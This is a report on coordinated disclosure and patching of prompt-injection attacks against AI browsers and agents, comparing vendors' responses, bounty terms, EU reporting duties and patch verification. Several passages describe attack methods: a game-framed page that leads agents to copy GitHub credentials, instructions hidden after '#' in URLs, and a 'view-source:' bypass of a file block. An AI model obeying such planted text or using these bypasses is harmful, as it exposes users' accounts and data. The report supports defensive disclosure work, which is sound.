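Vendors have usually fixed a reported attack when researchers showed that the code failed to enforce a rule. They disagree about attacks in which planted text causes an agent to misuse its legitimate access. Some treat these attacks as vulnerabilities, while others describe them as intended behaviour or a general weakness of language models that no single patch can remove.

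### From a private report to a public fix

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor gets time to fix it, and the two agree when to publish. Unit 42 and Google followed this process for CVE-2026-0628, which let extensions take over Chrome's Gemini panel. Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Google reproduced the attack and released a fix on 5 January 2026, 74 days after the report, and Unit 42 then published its account. The security site Anti-Abuse dates the report to 23 November, but Unit 42's own timeline is better evidence.

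CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE identifiers, and large vendors such as Google and Microsoft do so for their own products. The vendor is therefore usually the first to decide whether a reported behaviour is a vulnerability, although a researcher can dispute the decision. Flaws that a vendor could fix independently of each other get separate identifiers, so an attack chain may have several CVEs, or none if every step uses an intended feature.

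A bug bounty is a payment for a report that meets a vendor's published rules. The rules list the products and kinds of flaw the vendor will pay for, the proof it requires and the testing it allows. A vendor can refuse to pay for a report and still fix the problem.

### Why agent attacks fit this process badly

Reports can be harder to handle when several companies own parts of the attack chain. Zenity reported the 1Password vault attack to both Perplexity and 1Password. 1Password blamed Perplexity's browser but still published an advisory and added protective settings in late January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*. Either company could make the attack harder, so finding the root cause didn't settle which of them should act.

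Vendors also have to decide whether the product did anything it wasn't supposed to do. The answer was clear for Chrome's Gemini panel because Unit 42 had shown an extension gaining powers that Chrome was supposed to withhold.

It is much less clear whether there is a flaw to fix when an agent reads a stranger's comment and then sends a message, since the vendor advertises both features. A vendor can reasonably argue that there is no faulty line of code to repair and that a CVE for "the model can be fooled" would never close. Nolan (2025) reports in Fortune that OpenAI expects some attack methods against AI browsers will likely persist. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, partly agrees. "This is not a bug we can patch away," he told CTech.

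The argument for treating these attacks as vulnerabilities is that a vendor can often block the effect even if it cannot stop the injection, as Perplexity did with local files. Researchers are more likely to get a fix if they report a specific effect that the vendor can block, and the vendor can then test whether the fix works.

Attacks that involve a model are also harder to reproduce. An attack that works in three runs out of ten may fail the first few times the vendor tries it, and the model may have changed since the researcher found the attack. A useful report therefore includes the product's version and settings, the number of attempts and successes, and a recording of at least one success.

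Some vendors have declined coordinated disclosure. Trail of Bits left product names out of its January 2026 account of weak isolation in agentic browsers because the affected vendors had done so. Readers learned how the attacks worked but not whether their own browser was affected.

### Six cases compared

| Case | Reported | Vendor's verdict | Fix | Identifier | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
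| PerplexedBrowser (local files) | 22 October 2025 | Critical | Block in Comet's code, which Zenity Labs found effective on 13 February 2026 | Unknown | 3 March 2026 |
| Atlas attacks | 11 January 2026 | OpenAI acknowledged the risk on 17 February 2026 | No specific patch, but OpenAI says it strengthened its protections | Unknown | August 2026 |
| Agent127 | Unknown | Unknown | Google reportedly patched its part; unknown for Perplexity and Microsoft | Unknown | August 2026 |
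| Gemini panel in Chrome | 23 October 2025 | Google reproduced it; high severity | Chrome 143.0.7499.192, on 5 January 2026 | CVE-2026-0628 | After the fix; exact date unknown |
| OpenClaw | Unknown | High severity | Version 2026.2.25, within a day | Unknown | February 2026 |
| AutoJack | Unknown | Microsoft accepted it and called it a flaw in development code | Commit b047730, probably on 11 March 2026 | Unknown | 18 June 2026 |

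The OpenClaw row covers the gateway flaw that Oasis Security found. Zenity Labs has also published research on OpenClaw, but on a different attack, in which planted text leads the agent to install a backdoor.

OpenClaw's developers took one day to fix the flaw reported to them, and Perplexity took 114. The repairs differed in difficulty because OpenClaw's gateway lacked ordinary checks on who was connecting, whereas Perplexity had to stop an agent from using a normal browser feature. Perplexity's 114 days include a first fix, on 23 January, that left a gap. Zenity published its findings 18 days after confirming the second fix.

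Zenity Labs waited nearly seven months before publishing its research on two attacks against OpenAI's Atlas browser, and no patch was available when it did. In its acknowledgement, OpenAI referred to "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and called resistance to such attacks an active area of work, but did not promise to fix either one. Zenity presented the research on 5 August, four days before OpenAI retired the browser.

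Vendors' responses to Agent127 are the least documented, even though it could give an attacker a command line on the victim's computer. Zenity says it disclosed the attack to Perplexity, Google and Microsoft, but gives no dates and does not describe their replies.

In its account of AutoJack, Microsoft (2026) says that the vulnerable MCP code was never in a release on PyPI, the public library from which developers install Python packages. However, The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-release builds from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the code in both. Developers get those builds only if they ask for a pre-release or name the exact version, so Microsoft's statement is true of ordinary installations but not of everything on PyPI.

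Neither account gives AutoJack a CVE, although The Hacker News lists two (CVE-2026-26030 and CVE-2026-25592) for Microsoft's related research on Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft toolkit for building agents. Microsoft may have seen no need for an AutoJack CVE because it believed the flaw had never reached a published package, but the two pre-release builds weaken that reasoning. A company that searches its computers only for software with known CVEs could miss a vulnerable copy of AutoGen Studio.

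A vulnerability identifier matters less for a browser that updates itself, because most users get the fix automatically. But administrators who hold back updates still need to know which version fixes which flaw, and scanning tools can't look up a description such as "Perplexity fixed the calendar attack."

### Did only Google fix everything Zenity reported?

Zenity's August 2026 research covered more than 20 security issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, according to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*. SC Media reports that Google paid the researchers a $1,000 bounty and was the only one of the five to patch every flaw Zenity reported to it. The others said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, didn't think they were worth fixing or had seen them before. SC Media does not say which company gave which reason.

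Other accounts support the part of this claim about Google's competitors. SecurityWeek reported in August that the Atlas and Claude in Chrome attacks remained unpatched. CTech writes that some of the five companies issued fixes while others argued the behaviour was intended. Perplexity blocked access to local files, but Zenity doesn't say whether it also closed the localhost route, and Microsoft's response on Edge is unknown.

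The claim that Google patched everything comes only from SC Media. Zenity's own summary mentions a fix from Perplexity but not one from Google. SC Media's article also contains errors. It says OpenAI closed Atlas after 20 months, but Gulf News dates the launch to October 2025, about ten months before the closure. It also says the researchers had Amazon's assistant swap the order for an Xbox, whereas Zenity Labs says the assistant ordered a tablet and wrongly described it as an Xbox. Google may well have patched everything, but the claim needs confirmation from Google or Zenity.

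SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic classified the Claude in Chrome findings as "informative". On HackerOne, which many companies use to receive security reports, this label means that a report is useful but doesn't call for an immediate fix. That is surprisingly mild for an attack that took over a victim's Slack and X accounts. Anthropic may have considered prompt injection a known weakness it was already working on, but SecurityWeek includes no explanation from the company.

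According to Gulf News, OpenAI said that it had deployed updates earlier in 2026 to strengthen Atlas and that the same protections now cover browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. SecurityWeek described the flaws as unpatched. These accounts could both be true, because updated classifiers may have made Zenity's attacks fail more often without fixing the flaws they exploited.

Google has also declined to fix HashJack, an attack of this kind that Cato CTRL, the research team of the network security company Cato Networks, described in autumn 2025. The attacker hides instructions in a web address after the # sign. Browsers don't send that part to the website, so it doesn't reach the site or a network filter, but an AI assistant may read it. Particle.news' *‘HashJack’ Exposes AI Browser Weakness as Microsoft and Perplexity Patch, Google Declines* reports that Microsoft fixed Edge's assistant on 27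 October and Perplexity finished its fix for Comet on 18 November. Google rated the behaviour low severity and marked it "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Claude for Chrome and Atlas resisted the attack.

This disagreement may arise partly because the products can do different things. Cato's tests showed that Comet could send out a user's data, whereas an assistant that only writes answers can mislead the user but cannot act. If that was Google's reasoning, it would need to reassess its verdict each time Gemini in Chrome gained a new tool.

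### BioShocking: one report, six outcomes

LayerX, a browser security company, tested an attack that makes an agent treat a theft as a move in a game. The user opens a malicious page and asks the agent to solve the puzzle on it. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, which leads the agent to act as if normal rules don't apply. The puzzle then directs the agent to the user's work GitHub repository, where it copies login details and sends them to the attacker. LayerX used a harmless test file, and all six products tested completed the attack.

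| Vendor | Product | Reported | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Perplexity | Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark | Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigmabrowser | Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Anthropic | Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

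LayerX reported all these outcomes. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Infosecurity magazine contacted the vendors but includes no replies, so the vendors' reasons are unknown. "Closed or ignored" could mean that Perplexity considered the report and rejected it, or that nobody properly read it. Anthropic, however, attempted a patch, so it presumably accepted that there was something to fix.

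Perplexity received the BioShocking report two days before the PerplexedBrowser report, which it rated critical. Both attacks used text on a web page to steal login details, but PerplexedBrowser took them from the user's disk, while BioShocking took them from a website the agent was allowed to visit. Perplexity could block file addresses without making Comet much less useful, but not GitHub. It could still have adopted LayerX's suggestion that the agent ask the user before copying data from a signed-in account.

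Perplexity had reacted similarly to another LayerX report. In October 2025, LayerX described CometJacking, in which a prompt inside a link made Comet send out data from connected services. Perplexity at first decided that the attack had no security impact, according to aicentral, a commentary newsletter. The newsletter also says that in November, after researchers had published the problem, Perplexity silently disabled a connection in Comet that gave system-level access to the user's computer. A silent fix protects users who update, but it leaves exposed users unaware that they should check for signs of an attack.

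### The Washington study and the missing end-to-end attack

Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent the results of their University of Washington study to every company whose browser they had tested. According to the Hungarian news site Origo, Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged constructively in the researchers' view, Anthropic and Firefox's developers did not respond, and Perplexity and OpenAI objected that the researchers had not demonstrated an end-to-end attack.

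The objection is partly valid for Comet, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not get it to follow a page's instructions. An end-to-end demonstration starts with an ordinary user request and ends with the attacker holding the data.

OpenAI's case is weaker, because the researchers did complete their attack on Atlas. OpenAI may have objected that the test was artificial, since a real victim would be unlikely to tell an agent to do whatever a page specified, but Origo doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this was its objection.

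Wang and colleagues later used planted text to make both Comet and Atlas leak private data during harmless tasks, which largely answered the objection. The Washington findings had correctly identified exploitable products. A vendor that waits for a complete attack before acting on a missing boundary risks an attacker writing the injection first.

A vendor needs some standard of proof because it may receive many reports that describe a possible attack without testing it. It could ask for different evidence depending on the claim. If a researcher claims that a boundary is missing, the report should only need to show that the agent can cross it when the user tells it to. If the researcher claims that attackers can exploit the gap today, the report should include a working injection and a success rate.

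The five large vendors' responses to the four shared sets of findings were as follows:

| Finding | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HashJack | Product resisted the attack | Product resisted the attack | Intended behaviour | Fixed | Fixed |
| BioShocking | Fixed | Patch failed | Not tested | Not tested | Closed or ignored |
| Washington study | Objected that there was no end-to-end attack | No response | Engaged | Engaged | Objected that there was no end-to-end attack |
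| Zenity's August research | Acknowledged, and strengthened protections | "Informative" for the Claude attack | Fixed everything, according to SC Media | Unknown | Blocked file access; otherwise unknown |

### What the vendors pay for

Most bounty programmes distinguish a hijacked agent from a jailbreak, in which users get a model to break its rules in their own session. A jailbreak may produce harmful text, but it doesn't give an attacker access to someone else's account.

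The table lists terms the companies announced in 2025 and early 2026. Companies revise these terms often, so researchers should read the current rules before testing.

| Company | What is in scope | Proof required | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Planted text that makes a user's agent do harm or leak private data | The attack works at least half the time | $100,000 for exceptional security flaws; unknown for hijacked agents |
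| Anthropic | Security flaws, with a separate programme for jailbreaks | Unknown for hijacked agents | $25,000 for a jailbreak that works across many prohibited topics; unknown for hijacked agents |
| Google | Serious flaws in Chrome's agent | A demonstrated breach of a security boundary | $20,000 |
| Microsoft | Flaws in its Copilot assistants, including the one in Edge | Steps that reproduce the flaw, and an effect on someone other than the attacker | $30,000 |
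| Perplexity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI's 50% threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. A planted comment that hijacks one agent in ten falls well below the threshold, even though many agents might read it. A researcher could improve the text until it works half the time, as a serious attacker would.

Google's condition concerns whether an attack crosses the agent's boundary, not how often it succeeds. A researcher who shows that Chrome's agent can reach an origin outside its permitted set has found a violation of a stated rule, even if the injection took many attempts. This encourages researchers to look for gaps in code, but it offers less to someone who finds a harmful action the agent can take within its permitted sites.

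Google reportedly paid Zenity $1,000, far below its maximum reward. Google may have judged the effects to be limited, or only one of the findings may have qualified. SC Media doesn't say which flaw the payment was for and mentions no payment from the other four companies.

Perplexity rated an attack critical when Zenity showed a stolen local file, but it resisted or closed reports about data moving between websites. So a researcher reporting that kind of data movement should probably include a full recording that begins with an ordinary request and ends with the data on another server.

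### Who should coordinate when a local tool is involved

In Agent127, planted text led Gemini in Chrome to run code in a Jupyter notebook. Google owns the browser and the model, while the notebook has its own maintainers. The notebook worked as designed, so its maintainers may have no flaw to fix, but they could still warn users or require a fresh login before running code. The publication date also matters to them, because attackers can learn from the published research which tools to target.

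FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has published guidance for vulnerabilities that involve several parties, *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*. It advises vendors to keep contacts at the projects they depend on, to share information early with everyone who has to act, and to bring in a coordinator when the parties need help. The finder, a vendor or an outside organisation can coordinate, and no company gets the role automatically.

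For Agent127, Google is the natural choice to lead the response to the Chrome attack, because one rule in the browser could protect every local tool. The notebook's maintainers should hear about the attack before publication and have time to comment on the advice to users. Zenity lists only the three browser vendors as companies it informed. It is unknown whether anyone also told the developers of Jupyter, Ollama, Open WebUI and pgAdmin.

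When another company has weakened a tool's defaults, that company should lead the repair instead of the tool's maintainers. In the NemoClaw case that Cyera describes, that company is NVIDIA, because it controls the setting that exposes Ollama to the network. Ollama's maintainers still need to know about the problem, because other packages may change the same setting.

A researcher who can't reach a maintainer, or is dealing with vendors who blame each other, can turn to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It contacts the affected parties and gives them a shared place to discuss the report. It usually publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, though it can change the date if circumstances require. Zenity waited longer to publish, 132 days for the Comet file attack and more than 200 for Atlas.

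A fixed disclosure date prevents one slow vendor from delaying a warning indefinitely, but it can expose users of products that have no fix yet. Publishing protective settings first and the details of the attack later can reduce this risk. 1Password's advisory roughly followed this order, with users able to turn on the new settings in late January, about five weeks before Zenity published its research.

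AutoJack needed far less coordination because Microsoft's researchers found the flaw, its security response centre handled the report, and the maintainers of a Microsoft project fixed it.

### What EU law now requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. The Act covers software on the EU market, including browsers, extensions and desktop programs, and the reporting duty also applies to products already on sale.

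The manufacturer reports to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, through a shared platform:

1. It sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the event.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about it.
3. It sends a final report, for a vulnerability within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, and for a severe incident within a month of the fuller notification.

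The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how they can protect themselves.

A researcher's private report does not by itself trigger these duties. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Researchers' attacks on their own test accounts don't meet that definition. Microsoft reported no exploitation of AutoJack, according to The Hacker News, and the published accounts of the other five cases describe only demonstrations. A vendor could therefore leave all six unreported without breaking this rule.

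That would change as soon as there was reliable evidence that criminals had used one of the attacks successfully. Zenity Labs has already described attackers trying to exploit CVE-2026-40217, a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that connects software to language models. Failed attempts may not be enough to trigger the duty.

It is less clear whether a vendor must report when criminals use planted text and the vendor maintains that its agent behaved as intended. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility" that a cyber threat can exploit, as well as a flaw, which seems broad enough to cover an agent that strangers can redirect. A vendor would be taking a legal risk by citing an earlier "intended behaviour" verdict as its reason for not reporting.

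The Act also covers a manufacturer's remote processing if the product needs it to work, so a browser agent whose model runs on the vendor's servers is probably covered as a whole. An agent that runs entirely as a cloud service may not be covered. Volunteers who publish open-source software without a commercial purpose are outside the Act, while organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties. How the Act applies to a project such as OpenClaw depends on who supplies the software and how they supply it.

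Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. If they find a vulnerability in a component built into their product, they will have to report it to the component's maintainer. This would help when a product includes its own copy of a tool such as Ollama, but not when the user has installed a notebook server separately, because that server is not a component of the browser.

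## How can one tell that a fix works and has reached users?

A fix works if the harmful effect no longer happens by any route, and it has reached users only when they run software that contains it. Vendors and reporters often call a flaw "patched" after checking much less than that. Perplexity's file block in Comet stopped the reported attack but missed variants. AutoGen Studio's maintainers repaired the source code, but months later the standard package site still had no corrected build.

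### Four meanings of "patched"

"Patched" can stand for any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Comet's file access | AutoGen Studio's MCP connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrated attack fails | Someone repeats the researcher's steps on the new version | True since January 2026 | True of the repaired source code, according to Microsoft |
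| Its variants fail | Someone who understands the fix tries other routes to the same effect | One variant fails, but the repair of another is unconfirmed | No published test |
| The underlying power is gone | A reviewer searches the code for every route to the effect | Perplexity intended this, but researchers got past the block twice | False, because the Studio needs to start programs |
| Users run the corrected version | The vendor counts installed versions | Unknown | PyPI had no corrected build in June 2026 |

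A vendor can't always remove the capability that an attack uses. Comet works without letting its agent open local files, but AutoGen Studio has to start MCP servers for its owner, so a reviewer would check that only the owner can start one.

### How Zenity got past Comet's file block

Perplexity issued its first fix on 23 January 2026 and asked Zenity Labs to test it. Four days later, Zenity Labs confirmed that the agent could no longer open file addresses the way it had in the attack. But the researchers could still browse the disk by prefixing the address with "view-source:", which makes a browser show a page's underlying code. Perplexity started work on this variant the same day and issued a second patch on 11 February, which Zenity Labs found effective two days later.

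Zenity describes a second bypass, which adds a few characters to a file address. Zenity disclosed it to Perplexity but gives no date and reports no fix. Until one of the two companies confirms a fix, Comet's users can't be sure that the gap in the block is closed.

Zenity Labs wrote in its March account that no prompt could make the agent open an address beginning with file://. That is a narrower claim than "the agent cannot read local files", and the second bypass may have let the agent read local files without opening such an address. The block was still a hard boundary, and its weakness was in how the code decided which addresses to refuse.

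Zenity Labs also does not give a build number, so users cannot compare their copy with the one that passed the retest. The published variant used a macOS folder path, and Zenity Labs reports no separate results for Windows or Android, where Comet also runs.

### Why matching the text of an address is weaker

Perplexity has not published the code of its block, but both bypasses are what one would expect from a filter that compares the text of an address. A browser turns that text into an action in several stages:

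1. It splits the text into parts, such as the scheme, host and path.
2. It unwraps any address contained in another one, and follows redirects.
3. For a website, it looks up the network address behind the host name.
4. It opens the file or the network connection.

A text filter checks an address before the browser interprets it. If the filter refuses any address that begins with "file:", one that begins with "view-source:file:" still passes, and the browser then removes the "view-source:" prefix and opens the file. The developer can add "view-source:" to the list of forbidden prefixes, but an attacker needs only one form that the list still lacks.

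Parsing the address first is better, because the code can then check the scheme the browser will use rather than the start of the text. This can still fail if the filter and the browser parse the address differently, or if a permitted page redirects to a forbidden one.

The check is safest in the code that opens the file or connection, because by then every spelling of an address has become the same request.

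A domain name can also lead somewhere else by the time the browser connects, a trick called DNS rebinding. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) describes how a malicious website could use this method to send requests to a local MCP server that had no login. The official MCP library for Python included a protection, but it was off by default.

A check at the moment of access must also distinguish the agent from the user, because Perplexity still lets users open their own files in Comet. If the check examines only the pages the agent opens, the agent might read a file the user has open in another tab. The browser should therefore also withhold the contents of local files from the model.

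### Retesting a repaired boundary

A tester should run the attack on the old version first. If it fails there too, its failure on the new version is not evidence that the fix works, because the attacker's test page may be down or the vendor may have changed the model on its servers.

The tester then has to find out whether code or the model stopped the attack. When Perplexity added the file block to Comet, it also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation. An agent that declines to open a file may therefore be following its new instructions, which the next model might not follow.

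Comet's fix is simple to test without planted text. Before the fix, the agent opened local folders when its own user asked, so a tester can ask it to do so again and watch whether the browser tries to load the page. If the model refuses first, the test is inconclusive. Perplexity's engineers could avoid this by replacing the model with a script, as Letterbox's team did.

The team should add each bypass to the old attacks it reruns before a release. The tester should also try the same idea elsewhere, for example by putting "view-source:" in front of a blocked localhost address.

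### AutoGen Studio's missing package

The Hacker News found the vulnerable code in two pre-release builds on PyPI. Microsoft's statement that the code never reached PyPI was based on an inspection that covered the default version, 0.4.2.2, but not those builds.

The package record supports the dates The Hacker News reported. In June 2026, pepy.tech's download statistics page, *autogenstudio*, still listed the later pre-release, 0.4.3.dev2, as the newest build. That build was released on 23 July 2025, more than seven months before the maintainers fixed the source code. The Hacker News also found no corrected build on PyPI, and it is unknown whether anyone has published one since.

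The maintainers also had not "yanked" either pre-release, which would have made Python's installer, pip, skip it unless a developer asked for that exact version. Developers with one of these builds had to install the repaired source code from GitHub.

Probably few people were affected. Neither pre-release was among the eight most downloaded versions, so each accounted for at most about 1.8% of the quarter's downloads, or about 1,700. The download count includes automated build systems, so the number of people is probably much smaller.

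The same statistics suggest that a corrected build would spread slowly, since the default version made up only a third of downloads. Version 0.1.5, from a much older series, was second, at 4.6%, perhaps because some projects specify that version.

The maintainers must publish any repair to the two old builds under a new version number. According to Root.cz's *PyPI nyní odmítá nahrání nových souborů po 14 dnech od vydání*, PyPI now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old, so that an attacker with stolen publishing credentials cannot poison it.

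It is also unclear who would publish that version. When Microsoft moved AutoGen into maintenance mode, it said the project would still receive security patches, VentureBeat reported. Microsoft's *AutoGen*, the project's introduction, now describes it as "community managed".

Companies may struggle to find the affected copies. Microsoft warns that standard software inventories can miss packages installed with pip, and recommends also searching files and active processes. For copies built from source, an administrator should look for the fix in the code's history, because the version number may not have changed when the fix was added.

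### When the update is the attack

Updating can also introduce malicious code. Microsoft recommends that AutoGen's users move to its successor, Agent Framework. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026, an attacker published two versions of Agent Framework on PyPI containing code that steals passwords and access keys. A developer who followed Microsoft's advice that day and took the newest version could have installed that code.

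The framework kept working normally. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the framework. Pip is a Python program, so using it to remove the package could run the code again. StepSecurity, one of the companies that found the attack, therefore advises isolating the computer before running Python or pip, rebuilding it from a clean copy and installing version 1.26.0.

PyPI quarantined the first malicious version, but the attacker then uploaded a second. Going back to 1.26.0 does not invalidate stolen keys. StepSecurity also warns that changing stored passwords does not cancel access tokens that a cloud service has already issued.

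Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, advises teams to install packages from an internal collection of approved versions. This protects against bad releases but can also delay useful updates, so teams need a quick way to approve urgent security fixes.

### Where the fix is

How much an outsider can check depends on where the vendor puts the fix. The times below are typical, not measured:

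| Where the fix is | Who can verify it | How fast it arrives | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Outsiders can test a numbered build, and read the code if it is public | Days or weeks after release, once the browser restarts | A later build, or a new feature that opens another route |
| Classifier on the vendor's servers | Mainly the vendor, since outsiders see only which attacks get through | Within hours, for everyone | A changed threshold, an outage or a reworded attack |
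| Retrained model | Outsiders can measure attack success rates but cannot confirm a rule | Weeks or months of training, then a quick release | The next model, a changed setting or a user who picks another model |
| Locally installed tool | Anyone, if the code is public | When the user installs it, which may be never | An old version, a changed setting or a malicious release |

A classifier is useful as a stopgap. It could have caught copies of the known invitation during the 93 days that Comet's users waited for the first file block. But outsiders can't tell whether a classifier is still running unless the vendor keeps publishing results.

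The fix also has to cover the step that fails. Retraining a model, for instance, would not stop AutoJack's script.

A useful security notice for a browser or local tool states the first fixed version and explains how to check for it. A notice for a classifier or model should give the date of the change, the products and settings it covers, and the attack success rate before and after.

### What happened to Atlas and its weaknesses

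OpenAI launched its Atlas browser on 21 October 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). On 9 July 2026, it confirmed that it would close the browser a month later (MacRumors, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down*, 2026).

The stated reasons for closing Atlas were commercial and practical. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explains that the company was moving these features into ChatGPT and Codex. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes the closure as part of a cut to side projects as OpenAI tried to catch up with Anthropic. Neither account connects the decision with Zenity's two attacks, which OpenAI already knew about.

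Retiring Atlas ended the attacks on it but didn't show whether they work on its successors. OpenAI says it carried its protections over to the ChatGPT app, but no one has published a retest of either attack on the app. The app supports multiple tabs, downloads and account logins. An agent with these features can still read a stranger's comment and act in the user's accounts, as both attacks required.

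One of Atlas's hard boundaries may also have changed. Atlas blocked its agent from localhost pages, whereas OpenAI lists reviewing such pages as a use for ChatGPT's built-in browser. The new browser may require the user's permission first, but a reviewer cannot assume the old block still exists.

A retest should repeat both attacks on the built-in browser, the Chrome extension and the cloud browser separately. For the shopping attack, the tester should use a test shop with its own chat assistant and check whether the agent can place an order through it.

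Users who left Atlas may still have a file of exported cookies. OpenAI offered to export them where possible, although it warned that other browsers could not import them. The file may contain logins that still work, so anyone who made one should delete it and sign out of the old sessions.

### Changes that should trigger a new review

Vendors often announce important changes as ordinary product news. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes record that on 24 February 2026 the company made the agent more persistent at tedious tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails. This probably helped users, but a more persistent agent could also complete more of an attack if hijacked.

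| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new source of content | ChatGPT gained access to iCloud Mail and Calendar on 27 October 2026 | Planted text in messages and invitations |
| A new power | The same plugins let ChatGPT send email and change events | Confirmation, and every chain that could end in a sent message |
| A new model, or new instructions to it | Atlas's more persistent agent | Attack success rates, and tasks the agent cannot finish within its limits |
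| New accounts or profiles | Atlas added separate profiles for several ChatGPT logins in March 2026 | Whether the agent can reach another profile's history and cookies |
| A new browser build | Chrome's automatic updates | Addresses, redirects, files and local services |
| A changed default or permission | An agent stops asking before it uses a new site | Every claim that depended on the old setting |
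| A new or updated local program | A developer installs a notebook server or updates an agent framework | Access to its port, and whether the package is genuine |
| A published bypass, even of a rival's product | The "view-source:" variant in Comet | The same trick against every similar block |
| A product that replaces another | ChatGPT's browser replaces Atlas | Every earlier attack and every earlier protection |

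A team cannot repeat a full review each time a browser updates, but it can automate the tests for addresses, files and local services and run them on every new build. When an agent gains a new source of content or a new capability, a person needs to look for attack chains that did not exist before. For instance, the iCloud plugins could give an agent that reads strangers' invitations access to a mailbox that receives login codes.
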